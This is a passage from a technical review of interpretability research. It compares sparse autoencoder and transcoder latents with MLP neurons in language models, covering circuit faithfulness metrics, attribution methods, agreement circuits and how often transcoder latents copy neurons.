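| TopK | 1,167 | 36.3% | 14 latents |
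| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 30.3% | 6 latents |

Structure was more common here, but a single shared direction was still rare. Removing a latent for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another. This makes steering with one fixed direction less predictable, even when the latent is described accurately.

The way the latents were selected weakens this result. For the ReLU SAE, the editing test selected 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the dictionary, and it's unlikely that all of them have much to do with countries. Frozen SAEs also do fairly well on the same kind of test, so passing it doesn't guarantee that a latent is meaningful. Repeating the analysis with random directions would show whether consistent effects are rarer or more common among latents than expected by chance. Hoang and colleagues also note that they studied only one layer of one model, with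 at most 64 contexts per latent.

Removing a latent can have no effect even when its direction is useful for steering. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports this for five pairs of features with opposite directions in an artificial setting where the true features are known. Suppose features A and B point in opposite directions, and the SAE has a latent only for A. When B is present, the latent's pre-activation is negative, so the latent is inactive and removing it does nothing. But subtracting its decoder direction from the activation vector adds B. Someone who only tested removal would conclude that the latent had nothing to do with B, although its direction can control B precisely.

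## Whether the model computes with neurons or with latents

A neuron or latent can have a clear meaning and still play no part in producing a particular answer. Researchers find the units that contribute by looking for circuits, which are small sets of units and the connections between them that account for a model's behaviour on one task. If circuits made of neurons are as small and accurate as circuits made of latents, then learning a dictionary of latents hasn't made the computation simpler to describe.

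### How to score a circuit

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and latents on subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". The metric $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

To test a circuit $C$, the researchers run the model while fixing every unit outside the circuit at its average activation over a dataset. Write $m(C)$ for the average metric in this run. In the same way, $m(\bar C)$ is the metric when they fix only the circuit's own units, $m(\varnothing)$ when they fix all units, and $m(M)$ when they leave the model as it is. Two scores follow:

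$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the metric is 5 for the whole model and 1 with all units fixed. If the circuit alone reaches 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the metric falls to 1.4 without the circuit, its completeness is 0.1. Lower completeness scores are better, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

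Both scores are necessary because units can duplicate each other. If either of two neurons can produce the right verb on its own, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron still produces the right verb when the first is held fixed.

The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so a five-token prompt has about 2.3 million units. Researchers can't test every combination, so they give each unit an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributed to the metric, and build the circuit from the highest-scoring units.

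### The earlier result against neurons

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the circuits in *Circuit Tracing* from cross-layer transcoders because they considered neurons too polysemantic. They first tested how well a transcoder can replace all of a model's MLPs at once. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

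In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested transcoders against the MLPs' original neurons, with every neuron activation below a threshold set to zero. At a given level of sparsity, the neurons were worse than transcoders both at reconstructing the MLPs' outputs and at preserving the model's predictions. They got the same result for Gemma 3 4B.

Arora and colleagues object that this test selected neurons by the size of their activations rather than by their contribution. A neuron can have a large activation but write in a direction that matters little for the next token. They wanted a comparison that used the attribution method Ameisen and colleagues applied to transcoder latents, with neurons in place of the latents.

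### Agreement circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B on four subject-verb agreement tasks. The easiest has prompts like "The parents", and the others put a phrase or a relative clause near the subject. For each task, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to find circuits and another 40 pairs to test them. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. The SAEs had eight times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions.

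Measuring the neuron activations $h$ instead of the coordinates of the MLP output $y$ made the largest difference, with circuits about 100 times smaller for similar scores. This is expected if the computation follows the neurons' axes, because a single neuron usually writes to nearly all 4,096 coordinates of $y$, so one unit in $h$ appears as thousands of units in $y$.

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents until the researchers also changed the attribution method. A simple attribution score multiplies a unit's activation by the slope of the metric, which is how fast the metric changes with the activation. Nonlinear functions can make this score badly wrong. For example, the SiLU of −2 is about −0.24, but its slope there is about −0.09, so multiplying the input by the slope gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients, the usual method, reduces such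 errors by averaging the slope over several steps, ten in this case.

RelP, which Jafari and colleagues (2025) developed at the same time, needs only one step. It treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by whatever number the function applied on that prompt. The SiLU turned −2 into −0.24 by multiplying it by 0.12, so RelP uses 0.12 as the slope and gets the right contribution. It also holds the attention weights and the rescaling factors constant. The score of unit $v$ is then

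$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{lin}}}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $x'$ is the matching prompt with the other number, and $m_{\text{lin}}$ is the metric in the simplified model.

A gated MLP needs one more correction because it multiplies two values that both depend on the input. If the values are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each value by its gradient gives two contributions of 6, which total 12. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to the product. These simplifications affect only which units are chosen, since the researchers test the finished circuit in the original model.

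With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is fewer than one in 10,000 of the available units, and about as many as the SAE circuits needed. Neurons also did well in circuits found without matched pairs of prompts. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons did nearly as well as SAEs, and wider SAEs didn't give noticeably smaller circuits.

The comparison favored SAEs by allowing an SAE circuit to include the reconstruction error as a single unit, even though that unit contains everything the dictionary missed. But neurons also had an advantage, because attention keeps running normally in a neuron circuit. The 200 neurons therefore don't have to carry the subject's number to the position of the verb, whereas a circuit of residual-stream latents has to account for everything in the stream at that point. The fairest comparison is between neurons and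 SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

Subject-verb agreement is also an easy task, because the answer depends on a single fact about the subject. Even so, the connections between neurons are hard to interpret. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the intermediate step, Texas, in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Arora and colleagues later looked for it in the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

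Their method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups that matched the groups in the transcoder study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Texas group, for example, has one neuron in layer 6 and one in layer 21.

The researchers then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capital of a different state. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted its label.

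The researchers knew which steps to look for and chose fewer than a tenth of the selected neurons for the six groups, so the groups don't show that someone without expectations would have found the same steps. The tests on one neuron in layer 23 are stronger evidence. This neuron is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By changing only its activation, the researchers switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on a majority of 50 questions.

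Descriptions would have been a poor guide for another task, addition. The researchers found neurons that contribute to the answer almost only when the sum ends in a particular digit. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 is about the format of years in texts on US presidents and history. Someone searching the descriptions for arithmetic would have missed it, though a neuron that helps write "2017" could plausibly also help write "47".

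### Latents that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two kinds of unit directly by checking whether transcoder latents have the same directions as neurons. To do this, they needed one input direction per neuron, but a gated neuron has two sets of input weights. Write $g$ for its gate value and $u$ for its up value. When $g$ is large, the SiLU hardly changes it, so the activation is about $g \times u$. The input direction that increases this product fastest is

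$$u\,W_{\text{gate}} + g\,W_{\text{up}}$$

If $g$ and $u$ are about equal, the neuron's input direction is $W_{\text{up}} + W_{\text{gate}}$. If $u$ is negative and about as large in magnitude as $g$, the direction is $W_{\text{up}} - W_{\text{gate}}$. The positive and negative sides of a neuron therefore have different input directions, and the researchers treat them as separate units.

A latent counts as a copy of a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 (0.7 in some tests) with the neuron's corresponding directions. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neuron sides per layer in 2,560 dimensions, so a random latent would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with the closest side.

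The table shows how common copies are in four Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, each with 262,144 latents per layer. The first two columns of figures are for a single layer two thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last two are averages over the first and second halves of the model, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Copies in the dictionary | Copies' share of activations | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
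|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

Copies are a minority of the dictionary but are active much more often than other latents. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size, partly because larger models have more neurons for the same number of latents. The number of neurons doesn't fully explain the rise, since the largest model has about 97,000 copies for 43,008 neuron sides, an average of more than two per side.

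The researchers examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the second half of each model, copies made up 14% to 59% of activations, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. Copies are therefore very common, but the researchers' summary that they make up over half of the activations in late layers doesn't hold for every transcoder.

A copy doesn't behave exactly like its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 strongest. This could be an improvement if the copy leaves out activations that don't fit the neuron's main meaning.

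Latents that copy single neurons also turned up in computations that other researchers had already explained. Of the eight clearest latents for character counts in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven each followed the response of a single neuron. Different neurons respond at different positions in the line, so neurons can divide a curved feature into pieces, as SAE latents do.

The case of addition is less clear. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that are important for it. In one transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski identified 87 latents that write to the same subspace, and 63 of them each closely match one of the neurons. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers consider them artifacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The 24 might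 act as a backup for the 63, or they might add more of the same output. The second explanation is plausible because subtracting the contribution of the 63 twice lowered accuracy further than removing it once, to 43.7%.

### What the other latents represent

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the latents that aren't copies of neurons mostly don't correspond to anything stable in the MLP. In one test, they compared transcoders trained from different random seeds, as earlier studies did for SAEs. Of the 262,144 latents in a TopK transcoder trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about 20,400 had a close match in a transcoder from another seed, and 12,600 of these were copies of neurons. With four times as many latents, the number with a match rose only to 22,000.

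JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. At the same width, about 67,000 latents had a match in another seed, but only about 13,000 were copies of neurons. At least 54,000 latents were therefore stable for some other reason, which the researchers don't explain. Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, so the result from TopK transcoders may not apply to the dictionaries that most outside researchers use. The matches don't prove that the MLP uses those 54,000 directions, since both transcoders were trained on the same text.

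The number of latents that resemble neurons depends on how researchers train the transcoder, including the directions its latents start from, as well as on the model. In the TopK transcoders, latents that weren't copies often stayed close to their random initial directions, with a median cosine of 0.48. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the latents that were still active had moved far from theirs. When the researchers started TopK latents at neuron directions instead, the share whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%.

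Another test compares how a transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The MLP's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active latents, each contributing the outer product of its decoder and encoder directions. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. It was still about 0.3 when the sum included only the latents that copy neurons, and about 0.05 when it included only the other latents.

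This test favours neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose that $n$ neurons always become active together and to the same degree in real text. Let their input directions $e_i$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and their output directions $w_i$ as well. A single latent could represent the whole group, and the two Jacobians would be

$$J_{\text{neurons}} = \sum_i w_i e_i^T, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^T$$

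When the input changes along the sum of the $e_i$, as it does in real text, both matrices give the same change in output. But their cosine similarity is only $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 for 25 neurons, because they differ for changes that would affect one neuron without the others. A low score is therefore good evidence that a latent doesn't follow the MLP's individual steps, but weaker evidence that it poorly describes the MLP's behaviour on real text.

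Even a network with the same design as the original MLP doesn't always recover its neurons. The researchers trained a second MLP, with the same structure and number of neurons, to copy the MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was only 0.023, but just 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in the copy. Low error therefore doesn't guarantee that a transcoder's latents are the MLP's own neurons.

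### Reconstruction and prediction

The researchers also returned to the test that neurons had failed in 2025. They kept only the strongest neuron sides in every layer and measured how this changed the model's predictions, using the KL divergence. If the original model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$ and the modified one gives it $q_i$, this is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In Gemma 3 4B, the reduced set of neurons had a high KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. This is probably partly because Gemma 3 rescales each MLP's output, so removing neurons also changes the scale of what remains.

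Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a matrix for each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but the FVU stayed considerably higher. The same happened in the other models they tested. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

The comparison isn't equal, however, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence and gave the transcoders no such correction. For Gemma 3 4B, the correction adds about 6.6 million parameters per layer. A fairer test would fit the same kind of matrix to the transcoders' outputs. The result still shows that the strongest neurons contain most of the information needed for the predictions, since a linear map can't add information that the neurons lack.

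### Where transcoders do better

The results of tests of meaning depend on which activations the tests include. In the sorting test, a judge model sees ten excerpts that activate one unit, ten that activate another, and one more that it must assign to one of the two units. Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

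Sorting excerpts is also easier than describing what a neuron responds to. If one neuron responds to poetry and dice and another to tax law, the judge can sort every excerpt correctly even though the first neuron has two meanings. Neurons can therefore score well on their strongest activations and still be somewhat polysemantic. The lower scores across the whole range of activations are harder to dismiss.

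Shabalin and Piotrowski used probing to test how well the single best unit could identify the right texts in each of 113 classification tasks. Neurons matched or beat the best available transcoder in all eight models. Shabalin and Piotrowski also cite Ye and colleagues (2025), who treated neurons above a threshold as if they were an SAE's latents and found that these neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. Partly random dictionaries also score high on some of those benchmarks, so a tie is weak evidence that either set of units is the right one.

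Transcoder latents were clearly better than neurons at detecting particular pairs of words. The researchers tested 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they chose the latent and the neuron in the first six layers that best separated texts containing the phrase from texts containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, this was true for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons.

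In each of these layers, a classifier that used eight neurons could still identify the phrases almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98 where guessing gives 0.5. So the model may represent "social security" through a combination of neurons, and a dictionary is useful because it turns that combination into one unit. Transcoders differ in how well they do this. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK one.

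A similar combination of three neurons was active in layer 22 when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to many colours and the word "color", and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted", "teddy" and "red". Each neuron also responds to other words, but "red" is the one they have in common.

One of the researchers' TopK transcoders had latents that were most active only on the token "red". Using $w_{5039}$ for the output direction of neuron 5039, and so on, the decoder direction of one such latent was approximately

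$$0.68\,w_{5039} + 0.38\,w_{7405} + 0.15\,w_{10100} + 0.09\,w_{4137}$$

The first is the neuron for "red" and "transparent", and the second is the neuron for colours. This sum has a cosine of 0.85 with the latent's direction, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The latent is therefore easier to describe than the neurons, and it is still clear which neurons it combines. But the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer had only copies of the three neurons in its circuit, so not every transcoder found a single unit for "red". The researchers call this case preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity.

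### What neuron circuits leave out

Most of the evidence for neurons concerns strong activations in the later layers. In circuits that Shabalin and Piotrowski built from transcoder latents, copies of neurons made up around 40% or more of the units in the last third of the model, but at most a third of those in the first third. They suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would fit the results for word pairs. Groups of weak activations may also matter together, and neither neuron circuits nor sorting tests on the strongest examples would reveal much about them.

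Mixture-of-experts models have so many neurons that a transcoder may offer little advantage. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 latents has about one latent for each side of each neuron. When the researchers trained such a transcoder, only 25.6% of the neurons appeared among its latents. They advise against using transcoders for these models.

Having more neurons may also make each one more specific. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in the experts that the router selects passed the word-pair test for 20.1% of phrases, while neurons in the dense models passed it for almost none. But this work is at an early stage, and all 13 transcoders in the main comparison were for dense models.

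The more basic limit is that neurons exist only in the MLPs, not in attention or the residual stream. Arora and colleagues can trace how one neuron affects another through attention, but their method holds the attention weights constant, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to the word "Dallas". The method of Ameisen and colleagues has the same gap, so transcoders have no advantage here. SAEs can at least decompose attention outputs and the residual stream.

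One could also train a model whose own units are easier to read. Arora and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) as an example. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, 4,096 in each of the gate, up and down projections. If all but 20 were zero, one could list what the neuron reads and writes.

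Sparse weights would also give the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would turn most of the zeros into other numbers. Individual dimensions of the stream could then have their own meanings. But researchers have to train a model with sparse weights from scratch, and finding clean neurons in a model built to have them wouldn't show that ordinary models have them.
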